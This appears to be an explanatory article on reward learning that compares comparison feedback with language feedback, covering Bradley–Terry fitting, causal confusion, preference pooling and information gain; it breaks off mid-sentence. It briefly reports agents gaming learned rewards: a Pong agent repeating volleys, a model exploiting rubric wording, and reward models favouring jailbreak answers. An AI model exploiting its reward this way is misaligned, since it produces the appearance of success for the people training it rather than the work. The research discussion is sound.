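# Language feedback and comparison feedback as evidence of what people want from AI agents

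## The two kinds of feedback and what reliability means

In reward learning, a machine learning system works out its objective from evidence about what a person wants. Two common kinds of evidence are the person's choices between options (comparison feedback) and what the person says or writes (language feedback). Researchers use both to train robots and chatbots, and they disagree about which gives the sounder objective.

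A robot arm fetching a spoon might pass closer to a hot stove than the person watching would like. She could give comparison feedback by picking the better of two recordings of the arm, or language feedback by saying "move farther from the stove". *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of this situation with a real arm. Ten people taught the arm to fetch a spoon hung on a wall above a pan on a stove, sometimes by choosing and sometimes by typing.

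A trajectory is one complete stretch of an agent's behaviour, here the arm's whole movement. Formally it is a list of situations, each paired with the action the arm took in it. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its speed or its distance from the stove. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, and it stands in for what the person wants. The simplest kind, which Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, use for a robot arm, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

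R(τ) = w₁θ₁(τ) + w₂θ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is the trajectory, the θs are its features and the ws are the weights. Suppose speed and distance from the stove both run from 0 to 1. Trajectory A is fast but passes close to the stove (speed 0.9, distance 0.2), and trajectory B is slower but stays farther away (0.5 and 0.6). Someone who gives speed a weight of 1 and distance a weight of 3 scores A at 1.5 and B at 2.3. Someone with the opposite weights prefers A, 2.9 to 2.1. The weights represent the person's preferences, and in this simple setting learning from feedback means estimating them. Many systems have the same aim but replace the weighted sum with a neural network whose features nobody has named.

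In comparison feedback, a person chooses the best of two or more options, giving a judgment such as "B is better than A". The learner looks for a reward function that makes those choices likely. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing an option rises with its advantage in reward.

Language feedback is any sentence about behaviour that a learner uses as evidence of what the speaker wants. It comes in four forms.

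- A critique judges one piece of behaviour and says what is wrong or right with it and why: "That was too close to the stove, and the sleeve on the arm could have caught fire."
- An instruction says what to do in the present situation: "Go round the left side of the counter."
- A description says what is good or bad in general, and so gives part of the reward function: "Keep away from hot things." It still holds tomorrow, in a different kitchen.
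- A comparative utterance asks for more or less of something relative to what the speaker has just seen: "Move farther from the stove."

The literature doesn't divide feedback this neatly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "critique" even for a bare mark of good or bad, and it sorts feedback partly by whether the person means to evaluate, instruct or describe. Comparative utterances such as "move farther from the stove" are a hybrid because they name a feature, as a description does, but depend on a baseline for their meaning, as a choice does.

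### How comparisons became the usual method

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and for most of the field's history engineers wrote the reward function by hand. This works for a game with a score but badly for a task like scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The reward function has to use the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often rewards behaviour nobody wanted. Human demonstrations help only when a person can perform the task, and Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. A person also cannot score everything an agent does, because training may take thousands of hours of experience. The solution is to collect a modest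 number of human judgements, fit a reward function to them, and train the agent with that function.

Two research groups independently proposed learning from preferences in this way in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to the neural networks of their day. Their raters watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and needed three to five seconds per answer. With 700 answers, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 answers, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function. The researchers asked for comparisons because people's comparisons were much more consistent than their numerical scores.

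Language also influenced the comparisons in this work. The raters read a one- or two-sentence description of each task before they compared anything, and the researchers first stated the new goals in ordinary language. On one task, a four-legged walker, the agent learned more from human answers than from error-free simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the instructions, which asked raters to prefer a robot "standing upright".

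Developers of language models adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, gives the core intuition for why it works so well, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

By 2026 the large developers use a mixture of human and AI preference data, though Lambert writes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers. Anthropic also trains its models towards a constitution, a public document about the values it wants them to have, which it released in January 2026, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce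 training data, including rankings of possible responses, so some of the comparisons in the mixture are made by a model guided by that document.

Written criteria also enter training more directly, through rubrics, which are lists of criteria in plain language. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) covers methods that score each answer against a rubric. Unlike a constitution, which applies to every request, a rubric may apply to just one. The reward is often a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, as in the kitchen formula, but with sentences in place of measured features. Shan and Shao say rubrics are appealing because the reward in ordinary RLHF is a single number that nobody can break down. Free-form critiques of individual answers are less common. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls them a richer signal that is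 harder to collect and "not often used extensively in practice".

### Three things "reliable" can mean

Asking which kind of feedback is more reliable runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is how much a learner finds out per unit of human effort. A choice between two trajectories carries at most one bit, and the person has to watch both to give it. In the kitchen study, participants spent 11.3% less time on each query when they typed a sentence than when they made a comparison, even with typing time included. Nine of the ten called the language method time-efficient, and one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient and only six found language convenient, which suggests that time is a poor measure of effort, because finding words takes effort even when it is quick.

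Evidence has fidelity if it reflects what the person wants. A sentence can be very informative and still lack fidelity. Suppose the woman says "farther from the stove" when she is bothered by the arm dripping into an open pan. A learner that interprets her literally puts weight on distance from the stove, which is the wrong feature. Her choices between recordings would have revealed the mistake, provided some of the recordings kept the arm near the stove and clear of the pan.

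Comparisons also have problems. Tien and colleagues imagine one trajectory that is fast and close to fragile objects and another that is slow and well clear of them. A person who wants both speed and clearance has to trade one for the other, so her choice does not reveal what she thinks of either feature alone. Kaufmann and colleagues report that learning reward functions from comparisons is prone to misidentifying the cause of a preference, because each label carries so little information. For example, if every trajectory that avoided the stove was also slow, the learner may conclude that she likes slowness.

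Robustness concerns what happens when a system optimises the result. Maximising a literal reading of "farther from the stove is better" leads to an arm folded up in the far corner with the spoon still on its hook. Comparisons can also lead to this kind of failure. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley over and over, because the learned reward captured only part of the true one. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped, since raters could then judge the odd behaviour as it appeared. Shan and Shao describe a related failure with written criteria, in which a model exploits the particular wording of its rubric.

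One kind of feedback can easily be better on one of these counts and worse on another. A learner told to "move farther from the stove" knows within seconds that distance from the stove matters, which might still be unclear after a dozen choices, but doesn't know how far is far enough. A few choices between a wide detour and an absurdly wide one would show that, so comparisons may be more robust even though they are slower.

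### Why there is no neutral yardstick

An experiment can't measure fidelity by comparing the learned objective directly with what a person really wants, because nobody has direct access to her wants. They show up in what she chooses, what she says, and whether she later endorses the result. The first two are the kinds of feedback being tested. Scoring a learned objective by how well it predicts new choices gives comparison feedback an advantage, while scoring it against her stated rules favors language feedback. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about grading professional work, where each method of assessment already defines quality and so can't be used to decide whether it is better than the other.

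Lambert traces this difficulty to two economists. Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman observed in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences. A hungry cook may pick the faster trajectory every time and still wish she took more care around the stove. If she says so, her words disagree with her choices, and it is not obvious which to treat as the error.

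Later endorsement doesn't solve this problem, because it is also a judgement and it changes over time. The kitchen participants rated the best trajectory under the learned reward after every five queries. With language feedback, the average rating fell between the fifth query and the tenth, even though the learner had more feedback by then. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the small sample or to people being more lenient early on.

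The most common workaround is to simulate the person. Researchers pick some weights, generate choices and sentences from them, and check whether the learner recovers the weights. This gives an exact score, but it assumes that the person's wants are a weighted sum and that their remarks follow a rule the researchers chose. It therefore tests the learning method much better than it tests the feedback.

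Another workaround is to make the options differ in quality by design. *JudgmentBench* used a language model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Then 51 lawyers judged the answers, either by choosing the better of two or by scoring each one against a rubric. The choices matched the intended order far better, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150 for the rubric scores (1 would be perfect agreement). They were also faster, at a median of 1.9 minutes per judgement against 4.7.

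The gap is large, but the better answers also tended to be longer. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which answer was longer and estimated, under a simplifying assumption, that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. They don't call all of this bias, because good legal work may take more words. Two features of the study also limit what it shows about language feedback. Other experts had written the rubrics beforehand, so the lawyers had no chance to give their own reasons. And "excellent" meant whatever the model produced when a prompt asked for high degrees of six qualities, including precision and nuance, so the standard used to judge the choices was itself a written description.

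We can still ask which kind of feedback is more faithful, but any answer needs to include the measure used. Agreement between different measures is stronger evidence than a high score on one.

The first argument for comparisons is that they are easy for people to give. The woman in the kitchen doesn't need to know why she prefers B, and no one has to work out what she means by "farther". Her choice also reflects everything she noticed, including things she would never think to mention. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may likewise recognise persuasive qualities that they could not have listed in advance.

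The case for language feedback is that people can name the feature they care about, whereas a learner has to guess it from their choices between options. People can also describe behaviour that no recording shows, such as by saying "never reach over a child" before any robot arm has done so. Others can then read what they said, argue with it and correct it, which is hard to do with several thousand recorded choices.

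## How choices between options become an objective

In the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the probability that a person picks trajectory B over trajectory A is

P(B over A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A))))

Here R is the person's reward function, and exp(x) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. When the rewards are equal, the person picks B half the time. When B's reward is higher by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 98% for a gap of 4. So the model allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the options are nearly equal.

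In practice the learner has the choices and needs to find R. It starts with a guess, such as a weight of zero on every feature, and works out how probable each recorded choice would be if the guess were right. The loss measures how badly the guess does:

loss = −Σ log P(chosen over rejected)

The sum runs over all the choices. A choice that the guess made 88% probable adds 0.13 to the loss, and a choice that it made 12% probable adds 2.13. The learner adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and repeats. For a single choice, each weight moves in proportion to

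(1 − P(chosen over rejected)) × (feature value of chosen option − feature value of rejected option)

Surprising choices therefore move the weights most, and a choice doesn't affect the weight of a feature that is equal in both options. With a neural network, the learner uses the same loss but adjusts the network's internal parameters. If a person always picks B, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows and never reaches a minimum. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) deals with this by adding a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a single best answer.

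### Which feature caused the choice

Suppose trajectory B is one unit slower than trajectory A and one unit farther from the stove. Maya likes the arm to move slowly and doesn't mind where it goes, so her weights are 2 on slowness and 0 on distance. Tom only wants it away from the stove, so his weights are 0 and 2. B therefore scores 2 higher than A for both of them, and each chooses B with probability 0.88. Because the probabilities are the same, even a thousand choices between A and B would not show whether a person has Maya's weights or Tom's.

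The learner still has to assign a weight to each feature. Because the two features differ by the same amount, the fitting rule raises both weights equally, and a learner that starts from zero ends up with a weight of 1 on each. These weights fit the choices perfectly but don't describe what either person wants.

A different pair, C and D, solves the problem. D is one unit faster than C and one unit farther from the stove.

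| | Maya (slowness 2, distance 0) | Tom (slowness 0, distance 2) | Learner's first fit (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing B over A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of choosing C over D | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A choice of C is about 7 times as likely to come from Maya as from Tom, and two such choices in a row are about 55 times as likely.

If the learner never sees a pair like C and D, more data may not help. Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They ruled out human error by using a known reward function to answer 52,326 comparisons. The learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of new choices correctly, but robots trained on them did badly. The feeding robot succeeded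 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward, and the scratching robot succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 97%.

In the feeding task, almost every recorded movement approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, when it should have rewarded a short distance between them. Both values fall as the spoon approaches from the front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the difference becomes negative and keeps falling while the distance grows, so the learned reward scored a spoon behind the patient's head above a spoon at the lips. High accuracy on new choices did not reveal the error, because those choices came from the same kind of recordings.

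The standard reply is active querying, in which the learner picks its own questions. It can keep several reward functions that all fit the answers so far and ask about a pair that they score differently, as C and D do for Maya and Tom. Kaufmann and colleagues count this among the advantages of interactive feedback over demonstrations, since well-chosen questions can separate a preference from irrelevant noise. Tien and colleagues also recommend it. But somebody first has to produce a trajectory that reveals the difference, and ordinary feeding attempts don't include one with the spoon behind the head. Training a robot on the draft reward does produce one, and a single comparison would then expose the error. Active querying also can't help with a feature the learner can't measure, such as dripping that the recordings don't show.

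### What unlimited comparisons leave open

A learner could ask about every pair of trajectories as often as it liked and still not recover the whole reward function. Adding 10 to every trajectory's reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so choices can't determine this additive constant. They show that B is better than A, but not whether either is good. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can learn from a comparison label even when every answer in the comparison is wrong. The woman in the kitchen may pick B every time and still want the arm switched off. The learner can find this out only if one of the options is for the arm to do nothing.

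The scale of the rewards is also undetermined unless the learner assumes a particular amount of noise in the person's choices. If she picks B 88% of the time, the formula above gives a reward gap of 2. If her choices follow her rewards twice as steeply as the formula assumes, the same 88% means a gap of 1, because the percentage determines only the gap multiplied by the steepness.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what comparisons leave undetermined even with infinite data. If the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model with a known steepness, comparisons of whole trajectories fix each trajectory's total reward up to an additive constant. A person who never makes a mistake reveals less, because her choices give only the order of the trajectories and would stay the same if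 every reward doubled. When a person sometimes makes mistakes, how often she picks the worse of two trajectories also shows how far apart their rewards are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise don't carry the same information.

A robot arm whose movements always go to plan needs only a ranking of trajectories, because it can take the best one. When outcomes are uncertain, it also matters how much better one outcome is than another. For example, whether to risk a short route that usually works but sometimes spills the pan depends on how bad a spill is compared with a delay. Skalse and colleagues show that a person's choices between gambles would supply this information without any assumption about noise, provided the person weighs gambles by their average reward. Only an added constant and the overall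 scale of the reward would remain unknown, and neither affects which plan is best.

Comparisons also do not constrain the reward for events that cannot happen in the environment where people made the comparisons. If a wall keeps the robot arm from reaching behind the stove, the learned reward for reaching there is arbitrary, which could matter when someone installs the arm in another kitchen.

### Unsteady answers

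The identifiability results assume that a person has a fixed reward function and reports it with well-behaved noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested how consistent people's choices are. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on personal information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

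The sample is small, but it shows the pattern that the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Someone who, like Maya, picks B with probability 0.88 each time would make the same choice in 79% of repeats, so the strong preferences in this study were only a little less consistent than hers. The slight preferences were close to chance, and the researchers left them out when training their reward model.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of this unsteadiness comes from people having no preference to begin with, rather than from noise around an existing one. Their evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale, which people may give less consistently than choices. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and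 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first annotator had no opinion, and the second formed one on the spot, depending on whether the answer struck her as balanced or evasive.

A defender of the standard model can reply that choosing A in 75% of contexts is a weak preference for A, and that errors cancel out over many answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for some cases, and agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But they argue that errors don't always cancel. In a dataset where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent annotators gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in scores may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be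 inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

Another way to deal with near-ties is to avoid showing them. In best-of-N collection, a model produces N answers, a person or an automatic judge picks the best, and the learner pairs it with a random one of the others or with the worst. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derived the reward function that such data lead to. In the simplest version, where the rejected answer is a fresh random draw, the reward for an answer y is

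R(y) = log(probability that best-of-N selection yields y / probability that one draw yields y) + constant

When no single answer is very common, the reward for an answer y is approximately (N − 1) × log q plus a constant, where q is the share of answers that y beats. If one answer beats 90% of the others and another beats 50%, the gap between their rewards is 0.59 with N = 2, which corresponds to a 64% chance of choosing the better one. With N = 8, the gap is 4.1 and the chance is 98%. The answers are in the correct order in both cases, and the wider gap makes each comparison more informative.

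A large N, however, gives the learner few comparisons that help it rank mediocre answers. The winner of two draws comes from the worse half of answers one time in four, but the winner of eight does so one time in 256. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers takes most of the resources. Their theory assumes a judge who always identifies the best answer, which is optimistic for a person reading eight similar ones. Under the formula, the reward gap grew sevenfold because the experimenter changed N, so its size can't measure how much anyone cares.

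### Different people in one reward function

Most datasets combine choices from many people, and the learner fits one reward function to all of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a choice but is missing from the learner's data "hidden context", such as who made the choice, their mood and the instructions they had. They proved that when hidden context affects the choices, a learner using the Bradley–Terry loss ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

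Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises the average reward by 3.2 units. But four out of five users choose the response that omits it, so the learned reward is higher for leaving it out.

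Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also found a case where the majority favours the option with the higher average reward in every pair, yet the learned reward still ranks some options in the wrong order. Pooling fails when a minority cares intensely about one thing, but it is harmless under some conditions, such as when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

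The researchers also looked for the effect in a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was more harmless. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at telling which answer to an ordinary question was more helpful. A model that learned a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of that range, reduced the 25% figure to 13% with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

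How much can pooling cost the average user? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user" and compare the best achievable average reward with the average that a method delivers. They call the ratio of the two the method's distortion. Rewards in their analysis run from 0 to 1, and β is the steepness with which choices follow rewards. If each user makes a single comparison, every method has, for some population, a distortion of at least

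(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 5, a person picks the best possible option over the worst one 99% of the time, so individual choices are quite reliable. The bound is still about 2.5, so users may get only 40% of the average reward they could have had. Ordinary RLHF can do much worse, because its worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as it usually does. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head choices, stays close to the lower bound. These results describe worst cases, and a typical population may lose far less. They also don't apply to a kitchen robot that learns only from its owner.

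Response times offer a way around the limit. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence for each option and answers when the balance reaches a threshold. People with strong preferences reach the threshold sooner. The model reduces to Bradley–Terry if the times are ignored, but a learner that uses them can give quick answers more weight. The low-income student who instantly picks the answer about the Pell Grant then counts for more than the student who hesitates before rejecting it. The researchers proved that this recovers the average preference even when each anonymous person answers only once. The times also determine the scale of the preferences, which choices alone leave undetermined.

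They tested the method on real choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, it reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, while the standard method levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores are very close to 1, so response times could add little on this dataset. The theory also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, though some people are more cautious than others. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a less demanding method that uses only the order of response times within a group, such as the answers of one annotator, so a slow but decisive person doesn't look indifferent. Long chatbot answers pose a further problem because most of the response time is spent reading.

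### How much better

The Pell Grant example goes wrong because a choice doesn't record how much the person cares, and this can cause problems even when everyone wants the same thing. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method that uses only which answer won can always find the best model. Their proof uses two models, each of which gives the better answer to one of two prompts. Two developers can agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, and so want different models. The developers' data are identical, so any such method will pick the same model for both, and one of them will get the wrong model.

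The Bradley–Terry model estimates how much better one option is than another from how often people choose each. Whitfill and Slocum object that this frequency measures agreement rather than importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake and medical advice that isn't dangerous, so the model gives both improvements the same large gap. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair, so the learner can't observe the frequency and has to infer it from similar pairs.

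Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and annotators said this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. In a small test with models that differed on only three prompts, training on the amounts led to the model that the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The benefit was less clear in full-scale training, where the two methods favoured the better answer about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Training on the amounts did better when the researchers weighted cases by importance, but worse on matters of style.

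This suggests that strength of preference mostly helps a learner decide which improvements to prioritise. But nobody in the study paid anything, and people don't always pay what they say they would. The researchers also rescaled the amounts so that each annotator's answers had the same spread, which makes annotators comparable but removes any real difference in how much they care overall. Developers have sometimes had a simpler measure of strength and ignored it. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early annotators answered on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, and that training used only which answer they preferred.

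### Choosing without a vocabulary

Despite these problems, comparisons have the advantage that people don't have to explain their choices. A network given the recordings may learn to avoid jerky movements from someone who never thought of the word "jerky". *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) also attributes the popularity of comparisons to their being easier to collect than demonstrations or language, though participants in the kitchen study spent less time typing a sentence than making a choice.

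The chatbot study with the repeated comparisons shows that choices can reveal preferences people have not yet put into words. Participants preferred impersonal answers to answers that drew on what the chatbot knew about them, although one might expect the opposite. When the chatbot had instructions to use personal information where relevant, participants preferred the impersonal answer 41.9% of the time and the personalised one 38.7% of the time. When it had instructions to use as much personal information as possible, those figures were 49.3% and 34.6%.

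Afterwards, the researchers had a language model read the choices in batches of ten and propose criteria that might explain them. In one run this led to twelve features, including whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. A weighted sum of such features, fitted with the same kind of loss as in the kitchen example, predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people whose choices were not used to fit it. A language model that judged the answers directly, with access to the same personal information, predicted 59.6%.

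The participants did not have to supply any of these criteria, but the criteria are guesses about why they chose as they did. As with slowness and distance, the possible reasons are hard to separate. An answer that makes unwarranted assumptions may also be longer or more familiar in tone, and predicting people's choices well doesn't show which of these features they disliked.

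## How much information a sentence or a choice carries

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the possible answers to a question have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the answer, which is the learner's uncertainty about it, is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions would identify the chosen option. A toss of a coin that lands heads 88% of the time has only 0.53 bits, because "heads" is usually a good guess.

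What a learner finds out about a person's reward function from her answer is the information gain. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer once the reward function is known)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what she will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, because of noise in her answers, even if the learner already knew her reward function.

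Suppose the learner thinks a person is equally likely to have Maya's weights or Tom's. Maya and Tom both choose trajectory B over A 88% of the time, so the answer has an entropy of 0.53 bits whether or not the learner knows who is answering, and it carries no information about whose weights the person has. Maya chooses C over D 88% of the time and Tom 12% of the time, so the learner considers both answers equally likely, and the entropy is 1 bit. Knowing who is answering would reduce this to 0.53 bits, so the choice between C and D carries 0.47 bits.

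A choice between two options can carry at most one bit, however long or detailed the recordings being compared are. The entropy of a two-way answer is highest, at one bit, when both answers are equally likely, and the term that the formula subtracts is never negative. Noise reduces the gain quickly. Bıyık calculates in the lecture slides *Learning from Human Feedback* that someone who gives the wrong answer to a two-way question 5% of the time supplies about 0.71 bits.

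The maximum information an answer can carry depends only on the number of possible answers. A choice between two trajectories carries at most 1 bit, or 1.58 bits if the person may also answer "about equal". Picking the best of eight trajectories carries at most 3 bits, the same as picking one of eight sentences. But she has to watch all eight trajectories to choose, whereas she can say "move farther from the stove" after watching one.

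### Questions a person can answer

The formula also shows which comparisons a learner should ask for. An older method, volume removal, selects questions whose answers are hard to predict. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast to move, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The question splits the range in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. They also proved that volume removal rates a pair of identical trajectories as highly as any other question. Information gain is zero for such a pair, because the answer would be just as unpredictable if the learner knew the person's reward function.

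They tested both methods with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The comparisons also involved language, because participants first ranked features described in plain words to help them choose consistently.

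Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer, and stop asking when every question's penalty exceeds its information gain. This is close to the first meaning of reliability, information per unit of human effort. However, someone has to decide how many bits to subtract for each minute of the person's time.

The accuracy of the calculation depends on the learner's model of the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses the standard information gain criterion, but it drops the usual assumption that a person's choice depends only on which trajectory has the higher reward. Its model has a separate setting for how much each feature influences each answer. If a person comparing two trajectories doesn't notice the height of the arm, her choice carries no information about her preferences on height, even if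 the standard formula assigns it some.

### When a sentence beats a choice

Suppose the woman in the kitchen watches one trajectory and then makes one of eight remarks, each asking for more or less of one of four features: speed, height, distance from the stove and distance from the wall. Her reward function determines which remark she makes, and all eight are equally likely. A learner that always understands the remark gains 3 bits from it. A choice with a 12% error rate carries 0.47 bits, so the remark is equivalent to six or seven such choices.

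Now suppose the learner misreads a fraction e of her remarks and is equally likely to mistake a remark for any of the other seven. The gain is then

3 − H(e) − e × log₂ 7

where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e.

| Share of remarks misread | Bits per remark |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 |
| 10% | 2.25 |
| 30% | 1.28 |
| 55% | 0.46 |
| 87.5% | 0 |

A remark carries less information than the choice's 0.47 bits only when the learner misreads more than about 55% of remarks. The threshold is this high because the intended meaning of a misread remark could be any of seven others. When the learner misreads 55% of remarks, its interpretation is still right 45% of the time, while each alternative has a probability of only about 8%.

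These figures assume the learner uses the fact that she made this remark rather than another. Taken literally, "farther from the stove" shows only that her weight on distance is positive. If positive and negative weights were equally likely beforehand, that is 1 bit, no more than a noiseless choice. The other 2 bits come from which of the four features she mentioned, and they are information about her reward function only if people mention what matters most to them. The figures are also lower if some remarks are more common than others. If half of all remarks are "farther from the stove" and the other seven split the rest equally, a remark that the learner always understands carries 2.4 bits on average.

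The calculation leaves out the time each answer takes. If a sentence took 11.3% less time than a choice, the saving found in the kitchen study, it would provide at least as many bits per minute as long as the learner misread no more than about 57% of remarks. If a sentence took twice as long as a choice, that limit would fall to about 39%.

Systematic misreading is a bigger omission. If errors are independent and spread evenly, the learner can correct them by listening to more remarks, because the right interpretation will come up most often. But if a person says "farther from the stove" when the dripping bothers her, every further remark like it makes a literal learner more certain of the wrong feature. Information gain measures how much a learner's uncertainty falls under its own model of the speaker. That uncertainty falls here just as it would if the learner were right, so a high information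 gain is no evidence that the learner has understood her correctly. Choices can mislead a learner in the same way if its model of their noise is wrong.

Some bits also matter more than others. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) defines the goal as learning a reward function that agrees with the true one under a chosen metric, such as how well the robot behaves. By that metric, a remark about the wall is of little use if every sensible trajectory stays well away from it.

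A learner can use both language and comparisons, and there is some theory about which should come first. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves a result about demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do. Collecting demonstrations before choosing comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order, because the robot can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear. The argument extends to any information that a person volunteers. It would cover a general description such as "keep away from hot things", provided that what the person says doesn't depend on when they say it.

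### Learning when the reward is hidden

Counting bits works for a fixed list of eight remarks, but nobody can list everything a person might say. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, developed a theory that doesn't need such a list. At each step, an agent takes an action and receives feedback in words. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. They measure the agent's success by regret, the total reward it loses by not always taking the best action.

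The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a text that describes the whole problem. One of their examples is "the user enjoys fantasy movies produced in the 21st century". The theory makes these assumptions:

- The set of hypotheses includes the true one, and the agent can work out the reward of any action under any hypothesis.
- The agent has a hypothesis verifier, which takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.
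- The feedback is unbiased, meaning that the true hypothesis has the lowest average penalty for every action, although it may not have the lowest penalty every time.

The verifier can only rule hypotheses out. If the arm passes the stove and the woman says "too close", the verifier might penalise the hypothesis "she cares only about speed" but not "she dislikes the arm near heat" or "she worries about the sleeve catching fire".

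To measure how hard a problem is, Xu and colleagues count how many actions could still surprise the agent. An action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

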